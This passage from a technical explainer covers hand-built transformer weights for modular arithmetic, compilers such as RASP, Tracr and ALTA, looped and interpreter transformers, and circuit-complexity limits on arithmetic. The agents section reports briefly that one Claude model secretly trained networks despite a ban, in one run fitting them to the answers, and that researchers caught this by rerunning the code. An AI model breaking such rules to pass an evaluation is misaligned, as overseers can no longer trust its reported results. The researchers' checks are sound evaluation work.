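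For 5 + 4, the two points are (−0.22, −0.97) at 257.1° and (−0.90, −0.43) at 205.7°. The formulas give (−0.22, 0.97) at 102.9°, the angle for residue 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a trained transformer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later called it the *clock* algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

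Here are the scores for 5 + 4 at each of the three distinct frequencies:

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At one frequency, the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's by a *margin* of only 0.38. Summing the scores from all three frequencies raises the margin to 3.5, because each wrong answer scores well at one frequency and badly at the others. Part of this gain comes from adding three scores, but even their average has a margin of 1.17. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that for odd $p$, summing over all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies gives the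 right answer a score of $(p-1)/2$ and every wrong answer a score of −1/2.

A large modulus doesn't require every frequency. With $p = 113$, frequency 1 alone gives a margin of 0.0015. Adding frequency 11 raises it to 0.16, because residues that are neighbors on the first circle are 11 steps apart on the second. With $m$ well-chosen frequencies, the margin shrinks roughly like $p^{-2/m}$ as $p$ grows, so increasing $m$ in proportion to $\ln p$ keeps the margin from shrinking. Huang and Li credit Gavin McCracken and colleagues with showing in 2025 that transformers and simpler networks can work with about that many frequencies.

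### Gromov's closed-form weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for every weight of a network that adds modulo $p$. The network is not a transformer. It is a two-layer perceptron, which amounts to one feed-forward layer without attention, and its hidden units square their input instead of applying ReLU. The two numbers enter as one-hot vectors, so each first-layer weight is just what a hidden unit receives for a particular number. Leaving out constant factors, hidden unit $k$ has the weights

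$$\cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k a}{p} + \varphi_k\Bigr), \qquad \cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k b}{p} + \psi_k\Bigr), \qquad \cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k c}{p} + \varphi_k + \psi_k\Bigr)$$

for the first number, the second number and the output. The phases $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are random angles, and the output phase has to be their sum.

Call the angles in the first two cosines $u$ and $v$. The hidden unit computes

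$$(\cos u + \cos v)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2u + \tfrac12\cos 2v + \cos(u-v) + \cos(u+v)$$

Only the last term depends on $a + b$. Multiplying it by the output weight produces half the clock score, $\tfrac12\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, in which the phases cancel. All the other terms keep a random phase. Over $N$ hidden units, the clock terms add up to $N/2$ when $c$ is the right answer, while the others mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order $\sqrt N$.

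The weights are therefore only approximately right, and they become more accurate as the network gets wider. There are only about $p/2$ distinct frequencies, so a wider network repeats each one with new phases. The same weights work with ReLU or GELU at a larger width, but Gromov shows this only by testing.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) remove the randomness in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They expand the clock score into four products, such as $\cos x\cos y\cos z$, and compute each with two squaring units, using the same identity that reduced digit multiplication to squares. This takes eight units per frequency, so an exact adder that uses all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies needs $4(p-1)$ hidden units, or 24 for $p = 7$.

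Gromov's formula also covers more than addition. Replacing $a$ and $b$ inside the cosines with $a^2$ and $b^2$ gives a network for $a^2 + b^2$ with no extra units, because one-hot inputs let the first layer look up any function of a single number. The formula can also handle a function applied to the sum, if that function is invertible. For $(a+b)^2$, the weights reach only about 50% accuracy, because a nonzero square has two square roots and the output weights can represent only one of them.

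### Where a transformer gets the products

The clock multiplies a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which a transformer can do in its feed-forward layer. A head that attends equally to both tokens returns the average of their vectors, so a hidden unit can receive $\cos x + \cos y$. Pairs of GELU units can then approximate the squares needed to compute the product.

ReLU units allow a different route, with no products at all. The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint:

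$$\frac{(\cos x + \cos y,\; \sin x + \sin y)}{2} = \cos\frac{x-y}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\frac{x+y}{2},\; \sin\frac{x+y}{2}\Bigr)$$

Its direction is half the required angle, or points the opposite way if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle fixes both problems. Absolute values can approximate this doubling, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$.

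Zhong and colleagues give an explicit recipe with four absolute values per frequency. They call it the *pizza* algorithm, because the answer depends on which slice of the disk contains the midpoint. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, it arrives at 100.2° instead of 102.9°, which is still far closer to 2 than to any other residue. The scores are approximately

$$\Bigl|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\Bigr|\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

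The method is weakest when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the center and the first factor shrinks all the scores. At frequency 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 1. Other frequencies also help here, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

A sine activation, which ordinary transformers don't use, would make all of this unnecessary. Huang and Li's perceptron adds the angles and then computes the sine and cosine of the total with two hidden units. The same weights work for any number of addends. By contrast, they prove that a ReLU perceptron whose only input is the count of each residue needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ hidden units to add $m$ residues modulo $p$. For a thousand residues modulo 7, it needs at least 111.

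Attention can also supply the products, as an attention weight times a value. Claude's five-digit multiplier has a head that does this, and a builder can adapt it. At the token $b$, let the head attend to $a$ with the score $\ln(2 + \cos y)$ and read the value $(\cos x, \sin x)$. The 2 is there because a cosine can be negative and a negative number has no logarithm. With a large attention sink, the head returns

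$$(2 + \cos y)\,(\cos x,\; \sin x)$$

times a known constant. A second head uses $\ln(2 + \sin y)$, and a third copies $(\cos x, \sin x)$ so that the output matrix can subtract the surplus. Together they contain all four products in the angle-addition formulas, and the network needs no feed-forward layer. (Attention weights supply one factor and values the other in a trained image generator too, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026).)

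### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

Multiplication modulo a prime can use the same circle if the residues go around it in a different order. Take the powers of 5 modulo 7:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Power of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Every nonzero residue appears exactly once, which makes 5 a *primitive root* modulo 7. Every prime has at least one primitive root. The exponent is the residue's *discrete logarithm*, and multiplying residues adds their logarithms. The next power, $5^6$, is 1 again, so the logarithms add modulo 6, or modulo $p-1$ for any prime $p$.

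We can multiply 3 by 4 modulo 7 by adding their logarithms to base 5, which are 5 and 2. The sum is 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so the product is $5^1 = 5$. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If each logarithm is represented as a multiple of 60° on a circle, the same sum is 300° + 120° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.

A builder therefore only has to place each token $a$ at the angle $2\pi k\log(a)/(p-1)$ and change the output matrix to match. The network never computes a discrete logarithm, because the builder has stored them all in the token vectors. This is easy for a small prime, but for primes of the size used in cryptography, the table of logarithms would be impossibly large. Some cryptographic systems also rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

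In 2023, Gromov wrote that he had no analytic solution for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, gave one by putting discrete logarithms into his cosine weights. Zero needs separate treatment because it has no discrete logarithm. For example, no power of 5 is divisible by 7. Their perceptron therefore has an extra hidden unit that activates when either factor is zero and raises the score of the answer 0. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found the logarithmic order in a transformer trained to multiply nonzero residues modulo 113.

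The frequencies can't be chosen as freely as for addition modulo a prime. At least one must be odd, because $p-1$ is even for every prime $p$ above 2, and an even frequency maps logarithms that differ by $(p-1)/2$ to the same point. These logarithms always belong to a residue and its negative. For example, with $p = 7$ and only the frequency $k = 2$, the network maps 5 and 2 to the same point, since 2 is −5 modulo 7.

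A network that both multiplies and adds must switch from one order to the other. For polynomials such as $a^2b + ab^3$, Doshi and colleagues use one perceptron per term, turn each result back into a nearly one-hot vector with a sharp softmax, and pass the vectors to a perceptron that adds them. To add $S$ terms, this last perceptron raises a sum of $S$ cosines to the power $S$. This creates exponentially many unwanted products, and the width needed to cancel them also grows exponentially.

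### Angles or digits

Modular addition with angles needs no thresholds and no chain of carries. In a digit-based adder with tight hinges, an error of 0.1 in a column sum can make the adder output the wrong digit. With angles modulo 7, an error of a tenth of a step anywhere on the circle only lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.996.

The angle of a sum doesn't show how many full turns the sum has made. Modulo 10, the sums 3 and 13 have the same angle, so the five-parameter adder has to find the carry separately.

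Each circle also works for only one modulus and needs a token for every residue. A digit-based adder covers all ten-digit numbers with ten digit tokens. Adding the same numbers on a single circle without wrapping would require $p$ to be about 20 billion. The margin at frequency 1 would then be about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, too small for 64-bit floating-point numbers, which are about $10^{-16}$ apart just below 1.

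This margin is $1 - \cos(2\pi/p)$, or about $20/p^2$, and it causes precision problems at much smaller moduli too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers just below 1 are 0.004 apart, which equals the margin at $p \approx 70$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the spacing equals the margin at $p \approx 18{,}000$.

More frequencies widen the margin, but they also require more weights. Morwani and colleagues work out the best possible trade-off for perceptrons with squaring units. If the overall size of the weights is fixed at 1 by their measure, the largest achievable margin is

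$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}$$

which is 0.017 for $p = 7$ and 0.00023 for $p = 113$. Reaching it takes every frequency. Scaling up all the weights would enlarge the margin again, but it would enlarge the rounding errors in the scores by the same factor.

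## Can programs or AI agents write the weights?

In every construction so far, a person or an AI agent worked out how to turn each step of an algorithm into matrices. A compiler can do this automatically, just as ordinary compilers turn C into machine code. It needs a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do.

### A language for transformers

Weiss and colleagues proposed such a language, RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on whole sequences. Two of them, `tokens` and `indices`, hold the input and the position numbers, and elementwise operations such as `3*indices` treat each position separately. Only a pair of operations moves information between positions. `select` compares a value at each position with a value at every other position and returns a table of matches. `aggregate` then averages, for each position,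 the values at the positions it matched. Two lines reverse a sequence:

```
flip    = select(indices, length-indices-1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

With the input "hey", position 0 matches position 2, position 1 matches itself and position 2 matches position 0, so the output is "yeh". This requires a transformer without a causal mask, since the first position has to attend to the last. If a position has several matches, `aggregate` returns their average. For example, if every position matches all positions, averaging a sequence that is 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere gives the proportion of a's in the input.

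*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues, is a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. The correspondence is close:

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | token and position vectors |
| any other sequence | entries of the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | feed-forward layer |
| `select` | queries and keys of a head |
| `aggregate` | values of the same head |

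RASP has no loops, so a longer calculation needs a longer program and a deeper network. Tracr's feed-forward layers can also become very large, because when an operation combines several variables, the compiler builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of their values, as Leviathan's adder does for its totals. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) bases its predictions about longer inputs on RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP.

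### A parity program and its weights

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a new language and compiler. An ALTA program consists of variables that exist at every position, attention heads that copy variables between positions, and a function for the feed-forward layer. The network applies the same layer repeatedly, so the program can loop.

One of their examples computes parity. The variable `parity` starts as the input bit, and `done` starts as 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. Two heads copy both variables from the position on the left into `parity_left` and `done_left`. The feed-forward layer then applies one rule: if `done` is 0 and `done_left` is 1, replace `parity` with the XOR of `parity` and `parity_left`, and set `done` to 1. For the input 101, the values of `parity` are:

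| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (done) | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 (done) |

The last position ends at 0 because the input has an even number of ones. Without `done`, a position could update before its neighbor was ready, or update twice.

The compiler stores each variable as a one-hot code. With three positions, each position needs 14 entries: two for each of the four yes-or-no variables, three for its own index and three for the index of its left neighbor. The heads work like the copying head in the toy decoder, except that the query comes from the stored index of the left neighbor and the values are `parity` and `done`.

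In the feed-forward layer, each hidden unit tests one combination of conditions. Write $[\text{done}=0]$ for the entry that is 1 when `done` is 0, and so on. The unit that changes `parity` from 0 to 1 can be

$$\max\bigl(0,\;[\text{done}=0]+[\text{done\_left}=1]+[\text{parity\_left}=1]+[\text{parity}=0]-3\bigr)$$

This hidden unit equals 1 only if all four conditions hold. Its outgoing weights add 1 to the entry for `parity` = 1 and subtract 1 from the entry for `parity` = 0. A similar unit changes `parity` from 1 to 0, and another sets `done`. If `parity_left` is 0, `parity` doesn't change, so no unit is needed. Four more units erase what the heads wrote, so those entries are empty for the next layer. Seven hidden units are therefore enough for inputs of any length.

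A full table for the four yes-or-no variables would have 16 entries, so the saving from using separate rules is modest here, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. Recognizing 100 particular five-digit codes takes 100,000 units with a full table but only 100 with separate rules.

ALTA's addition program compiles to a network with six heads, a feed-forward layer at least 884 units wide, and $N + 2$ layers for $N$-digit numbers. That depth is expected from a loop that handles one column per pass. Unlike the contest's adders, the network produces the whole answer in one run, so it can't spread the columns over successive output tokens. It could still be shallower, since carry lookahead takes only three layers.

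The width of 884 seems excessive when two hinges can compute a carry. ALTA has little support for numerical calculation, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that its compiler can produce only a small part of the possible weights. A program that treats digits as unordered categories can't use the fact that 7 + 8 and 6 + 9 have the same sum, so it must handle all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry separately. This probably explains much of the width.

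### One set of weights for every program

A compiler like ALTA's produces new weights for each program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues instead wrote a single set of weights that can run any program. Some input positions hold instructions and others hold memory. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the input to the next pass.

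The computer needs only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ $a, b, c$ subtracts the number at address $a$ from the number at address $b$ and stores the result at $b$. If the result is zero or negative, the program continues at instruction $c$. Otherwise, it continues at the next instruction.

To carry this out, the network uses attention to look up the current instruction and then the numbers at its two addresses. It subtracts one number from the other, writes the result back, and uses the result's sign to choose the next instruction. The construction by Giannou and colleagues takes ten layers.

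Addition works by subtracting a negative number. Let $A$ and $B$ hold 47 and 85, let $Z$ hold 0, and let every jump lead to the next line, so that the branching has no effect:

| Instruction | Effect | $A$ | $B$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SUBLEQ $A, Z$ | $Z - A$ | 47 | 85 | −47 |
| SUBLEQ $Z, B$ | $B - Z$ | 47 | 132 | −47 |
| SUBLEQ $Z, Z$ | $Z - Z$ | 47 | 132 | 0 |

Multiplication needs the branch. To multiply 34 by 12, the program adds 34 to a running total, subtracts 1 from a counter that starts at 12, and stops when the counter reaches zero. Clearing $Z$ always gives 0, so the instruction that clears it can also jump back to the start of the loop. Each round takes four instructions, except the last, which takes three. The whole multiplication therefore takes 47 passes, or 470 layers of computation.

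A richer instruction set shortens such programs. *Loom*, a later looped design, supports 22 kinds of instruction with eight layers. It compiles C programs into a table of 155 × 1,024 numbers that holds both the program and its data, while the weights stay fixed.

### Percepta's interpreter

Unlike a looped transformer, which can overwrite its memory, an ordinary decoder can only append tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how the AI company Percepta built a computer within that limit. The network interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which C and C++ programs can compile. It has seven layers, 36 entries per vector, 18 heads and about 64,000 weights, excluding the token tables.

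The network takes the program as input tokens and writes a log of the program's execution, with at most five tokens per instruction. To calculate 3 + 5, it writes the four bytes of 3, lowest byte first, and a token recording that the stack has grown by one. It does the same for 5. Then it writes the four bytes of 8 and a token recording that the stack has shrunk by one.

The network must reconstruct the computer's current state from this log. For quantities that change in steps, such as the height of the stack, a head averages all the recorded changes, and the network multiplies the average by the number of tokens. To read memory address $i$, a head uses the quadratic keys $(2j, -j^2)$ and the query $(i, 1)$. The keys need two dimensions because if each were a single number, the score would always be highest at the largest or smallest key, and the head could never select the addresses in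 between.

Two-dimensional keys also make the search fast. Each key is a point in the plane, and the query is a direction. The highest-scoring key is the point farthest in that direction, and it always lies on the *convex hull*, the outline formed by a rubber band stretched around all the points. A program that keeps the corners of this outline in order can find the right one by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. After a million tokens, that takes about 20 comparisons per lookup instead of a million. The method requires hard attention, since computing softmax exactly requires every score. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax with only the $k$ best keys.

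When a program writes to the same address twice, both entries have the same key. Tzamos's rule for ties averages them, but the program needs the latest value. One solution is to add a small recency bonus, using $(2j, -j^2 + \varepsilon t)$ as the key for an entry written at step $t$. The newest entry then wins the tie, and as long as $\varepsilon t$ stays below 1, the bonus can't make a neighboring address win.

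Percepta reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The network ran a conventional Sudoku solver step by step and solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. This is fast for a transformer with a log of millions of tokens, but very slow for a computer. At five tokens per instruction, 30,000 tokens per second is 6,000 instructions per second, while a modern processor executes billions.

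The interpreter's weights were compiled, although accounts differ. *Loom*'s comparison table has "Constructed or trained, unspecified", while austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes the interpreter as compiled. Tzamos loosely writes that the model "learns an interpreter", which could confuse readers, but his next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Percepta also published *transformer-vm*, code that uses the same convex-hull search and has the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights".

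### Compiling into an existing language model

Percepta's network runs programs but can't hold a conversation. Other projects add compiled layers to a trained language model. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) reports that a system called Qwenputer put a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, and that its successor, QwenPU, ran a tiny story-writing model on such a processor. Each character of the story took about 25,000 tokens of internal computation.

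Chawla and Dhiman reduce this to one token by compiling a story generator directly into the layers. The generator's weights come from training, under constraints that let the compiler reproduce its arithmetic exactly. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if a whole-number sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, which takes two hinges, like the carry in column addition. The larger model stores numbers in bfloat16, which can't represent every whole number above 256, so the generator has to keep its sums small. This lowers quality somewhat, and the generator needs 1.145 bits to predict each character, against 0.894 for the model that ran on the processor. On ordinary text, the added layers output exactly zero and leave the conversation model unchanged except for rounding.

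A language model that can call a calculator doesn't need arithmetic built into its weights to calculate correctly. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), which compiles digital circuits into pretrained models, gives two practical reasons to build it in anyway. A single model file can run where outside code is forbidden, and the server doesn't have to interrupt a batch of conversations when one needs a calculation. If the software skips the blocks of zeros in the weights, the circuits add less than 0.06% to the number of multiplications.

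### Agents instead of compilers

AI agents can write weights without a compiler or a special language. Mehta and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks, 13 of them algorithmic (such as adding, sorting and finding a greatest common divisor) and four involving language. Each agent started from a file with a small transformer and an empty function for setting its weights. It could change the architecture but was not allowed to train the network or compute the answer outside it. After each attempt, the agent saw its accuracy on 200 examples and revised the code, for about 39 rounds per run. The final test on each algorithmic task used 2,000 new examples.

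Three Claude models attempted each task twice:

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithmic runs with 100% on the final test | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Median size of the smallest network with 100% on the 200 examples (parameters) | 166 | 41,600 | 100,000 |
| Accuracy at classifying questions | 87.3% | 86.6% | 71.1% |

The weaker models were nearly as good at finding a correct network, but their networks were hundreds of times larger. Opus typically had a working network within the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest shrinking it.

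The networks mostly implement textbook algorithms. For the greatest common divisor of $A$ and $B$, one of them repeatedly replaces the pair with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$, which has the same greatest common divisor. From 84 and 36, this gives (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and finally (12, 0), so the answer is 12. Each step needs only three ReLU units, for example

$$u = \max(0, A-B), \qquad v = \max(0, B-A), \qquad w = \max(0, A)$$

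The layer then adds $u + v - w$ to $A$ and subtracts $v$ from $B$. The network repeats this block 1,000 times, the number required for the pair (999, 1). Opus later found a version that subtracts large multiples first and needs only 48 steps.

Another network uses angles to find the smallest prime factor of a number $n$ below 100,000. For each prime $p$ up to 316, a unit converts $n$ into $n/p$ full turns of a circle. The unit responds only when the angle returns to its starting point, which happens only if $p$ divides $n$. For 3127, the units for 53 and 59 respond, and the network keeps the smaller prime. This network uses a cosine activation, which an ordinary transformer lacks, and the network that reverses words replaces softmax with hard attention, so some of these results concern modified transformers.

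To test whether the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe the best one for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt it from that description alone, twice per task. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100%, but so did networks that Opus wrote without any description, so accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions helped. Size is better evidence. The rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while those written without a description had about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions evidently conveyed the design as well as the task.

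The software couldn't enforce the ban on training, so Mehta and colleagues checked for training afterwards by changing the task data and rerunning the code that wrote the weights. If the weights changed, they depended on the data. This happened in 84 of Sonnet's 1,341 attempts, including a run that had fitted its networks to the correct answers, and in none of the testable attempts by Opus or Haiku. Mehta and colleagues excluded the networks whose weights changed.

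As with the five-digit multiplier, a perfect score on 2,000 examples does not prove that a network is always correct. On the smaller tasks, a computer can check every input. Parity of up to ten bits has only 2,046 inputs, and the compact divisor network, according to its code, makes no errors on all million pairs.

Results were worse on the language tasks, which have no known algorithm to translate. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative matches 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a negation. It clearly beats always giving the most common answer, but the agents' networks for recognizing paraphrases did worse than that baseline. The language networks also stayed near 190,000 parameters instead of shrinking to a few hundred. Mehta and colleagues conclude that current agents recombine familiar methods and don't invent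 new ones, and that nobody yet knows how to program deep hierarchies of features without training. An agent can avoid that problem by starting from a trained model. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) edits pretrained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters without computing any gradients.

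## What do the proofs assume about precision, depth and input length?

Two ten-digit numbers can add up to 19,999,999,998, which takes 35 bits in binary. A single-precision number holds 24 significant bits and a double-precision number 53, so Litzenberger's adder, which keeps the whole sum in one number, needs double precision. Two five-digit halves would each fit easily in single precision, but the network would then have to carry a 1 from the lower half to the upper one.

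Longer numbers eventually defeat double precision too. A theorem about every length has to state how the network may grow with the number of digits, $n$, and the quantities inside an adder grow at very different rates:

| Quantity | Bits for 10 digits | Bits for 100 digits | Bits for $n$ digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole sum | 35 | 334 | about $3.3n$ |
| A token's position | 6 | 9 | about $\log_2 3n$ |
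| A column total with its carry | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Precision is* the number of bits used to store each number inside the network. It is *constant* if the number of bits is the same for every input length $n$, *logarithmic* if it grows in proportion to $\log n$, and *polynomial* if it may grow like a power of $n$. Feng and colleagues treat 4-bit and 8-bit formats as constant precision and 32-bit floating point as logarithmic, because contexts run to around 100,000 tokens and 32 bits are more than enough to number them. This is a modeling choice, since a 32-bit format also has a fixed number of bits. A theorem about logarithmic precision therefore describes it only up to some input length.

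A single number needs roughly logarithmic precision in the input length to identify a position or hold an average over the whole input. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens should give each a weight of 0.001, which rounds to zero with 8 bits after the binary point.

### Two classes of circuits

To prove that *no* choice of weights can do something, theorists translate the transformer into circuits of logic gates, one for each input length. The class AC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays fixed and whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

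Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can be simulated by TC0 circuits. In the simplest case, a network of fixed width, each computation outside attention takes a few numbers of logarithmic length. These have only polynomially many possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can replace the computation. Attention adds up $n$ terms, so the circuit needs majority gates for that step. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the same parallelism that makes transformers suited to training at massive scale, and any architecture that is as parallel will probably have similar limits.

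*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* showed that constant precision lowers the bound to AC0. With a fixed number of bits, a running total soon reaches the largest number the format can hold, so the network can't count beyond a fixed limit.

Going above logarithmic precision doesn't help in the same way. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (Chiang, 2024) extends the TC$^0$ bound to precision far beyond anything practical. A version of Litzenberger's adder for $n$-digit numbers, with $3.3n$ bits of precision, would be a convenient design, but it would not take transformers outside TC$^0$.

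The ability to count also explains why theorists distinguish several kinds of hard attention. A head that must pick a single position when several tie can't count, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* places networks of such heads in AC0 at any precision. If the head instead averages the tied positions, it can compute a majority by itself. It gives every bit the same score, averages the bits, and tests whether the result exceeds one half. For 501 ones among 1,000 bits, the average is 0.501. Softmax with equal scores computes the same average.

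Svete and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that softmax attention can also imitate averaging hard attention exactly at logarithmic precision. Their proof allows the scores to be sharpened by a factor that depends on the input length. It is still unclear whether one fixed softmax network could do this at every length.

### Where addition and multiplication belong

Adding two numbers is in AC0, thanks to carry lookahead. Instead of merging blocks of columns in pairs, gates with any number of inputs can combine the generate flags $g_j$ and the propagate flags $p_k$ all at once:

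$$c_{i+1} = \bigvee_{j \le i}\Bigl(g_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k\le i} p_k\Bigr)$$

A carry leaves column $i$ if column $i$ generates one, or if a lower column generates one and every column above that, up to and including $i$, passes it on. Computing all the carries takes 55 AND terms for ten columns and $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ columns, but the circuit's depth doesn't depend on $n$. Each output digit depends on two input digits and a carry, so a circuit of fixed size can compute it.

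Adding *many* numbers is harder because it includes counting. If you add 7 to the sum of five bits, the result reaches 10 exactly when at least three of the bits are 1, so its tens digit is their majority. Similarly, adding 499 to the sum of 1,000 bits makes the thousands digit 1 exactly when at least 501 of the bits are 1. Any circuit that can add a growing list of numbers can therefore compute majority, and theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't. Multiplication is outside AC0 for the same reason, since the middle digit of a product such as 10100 × 10101 counts ones.

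Majority gates put both adding $k$ numbers and multiplying two numbers in TC0. To add $k$ numbers, a circuit can use majority gates with some constant inputs to test whether a column's total is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to $9k$. The highest threshold reached is the total. Grouping the columns then reduces the remaining carries to 0 or 1, and carry lookahead finishes the sum. Multiplication first computes the $n^2$ products of digits and then adds them in the same way.

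The difficulty comes from the growing number of terms. Adding three numbers is still in AC0, because a circuit can add two of them and then the third.

### How wide the network must be

For networks whose depth doesn't grow with the input, Feng and colleagues prove the following bounds on width:

| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two $n$-digit numbers | order $n^2$ is enough | constant |
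| Add $k$ numbers of $n$ digits | more than any polynomial | constant |
| Multiply two $n$-digit numbers | more than any polynomial | order $n^2$ is enough |

Here, "more than any polynomial" means that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial, there is an input size at which every network with that many layers and a width below the polynomial gets at least one answer wrong. The theorem doesn't specify that size, so it doesn't rule out a small low-precision network for five-digit factors.

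The proof for adding two numbers at constant precision uses overflow in an ingenious way. Take 478 + 256:

1. The vector for each input digit has a separate entry for every column of each number. The 8 goes into the units entry for the first number, the 5 into the tens entry for the second, and so on.
2. At each output position, a head gives every digit the largest score that the format allows, and every other token the lowest. The exponential of the largest score overflows, so the format rounds it down to its maximum, $B$. The sum of the six exponentials overflows to $B$ as well. Each digit therefore gets a weight of $B/B = 1$ instead of 1/6, and the head returns a true sum. Since no two digits share an entry, the sum contains all six digits intact.
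3. Feed-forward layers compute the column sums 14, 12 and 6, then the carries by the lookahead formula, and then the digits 4, 3 and 7. The lookahead terms account for the width of order $n^2$.
4. A final layer uses the position code to select the digit to print next.

(In base $p$, Feng and colleagues print $p-2$ as the smallest column sum that passes a carry on. It has to be $p-1$, or 9 for decimal digits.)

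At logarithmic precision, attention can find the right columns by their numbers, so the network doesn't need a separate entry for each. It also uses positions as a ruler. Suppose a head has computed $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of digits in some group, and the network needs $t$ itself. A later head gives position $j$ the score

$$-\Bigl(\frac{j}{t}-1\Bigr)^2$$

which is highest at $j = t$, and reads off that position's number. A similar search divides a total by a power of ten and rounds down. The scores are close together, though. For $t = 1{,}000$, the positions next to the right one score only a millionth less, so softmax needs very large weights to tell them apart.

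Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers, with three or five layers, in 32-bit floating point and in bfloat16. For adding two 32-digit decimal numbers, accuracy was 99.2% in 32 bits and 94.1% in 16. The gap was larger for adding three numbers and for multiplication. For adding three binary numbers, the 16-bit models' accuracy fell sharply at lengths of seven to ten digits, while the 32-bit models stayed accurate.

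Precision mattered in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain all of the results. Adding three numbers is in AC0, so constant precision is no obstacle in principle. The impossibility result applies only when the list of numbers grows, which the experiments didn't test. Feng and colleagues also used AWQ to compress the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, and its accuracy at adding three numbers fell by up to nearly 20%. Svete and colleagues point out that reaching TC0 requires growing precision only for the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. The drop therefore probably has more to do with damage to what the model had learned than with the boundary between AC0 and TC0.

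### Position codes and the rule behind the weights

In Feng and colleagues' adder for $k$ numbers, a digit's position code contains the index of its number, its column counted from the units, the group that the column belongs to, and the column's power of ten within the group. Much of the parsing is therefore done before the first layer runs. In "44055+18754+905=", a decoder that has just read the 9 can't determine whether the digit stands for 9, 90 or 900, because the rest of the number hasn't appeared yet. The digit's position in the sequence doesn't determine this either, unless all numbers have the same length. If they aren't padded with zeros to the same length, something outside the network has to line up the columns.

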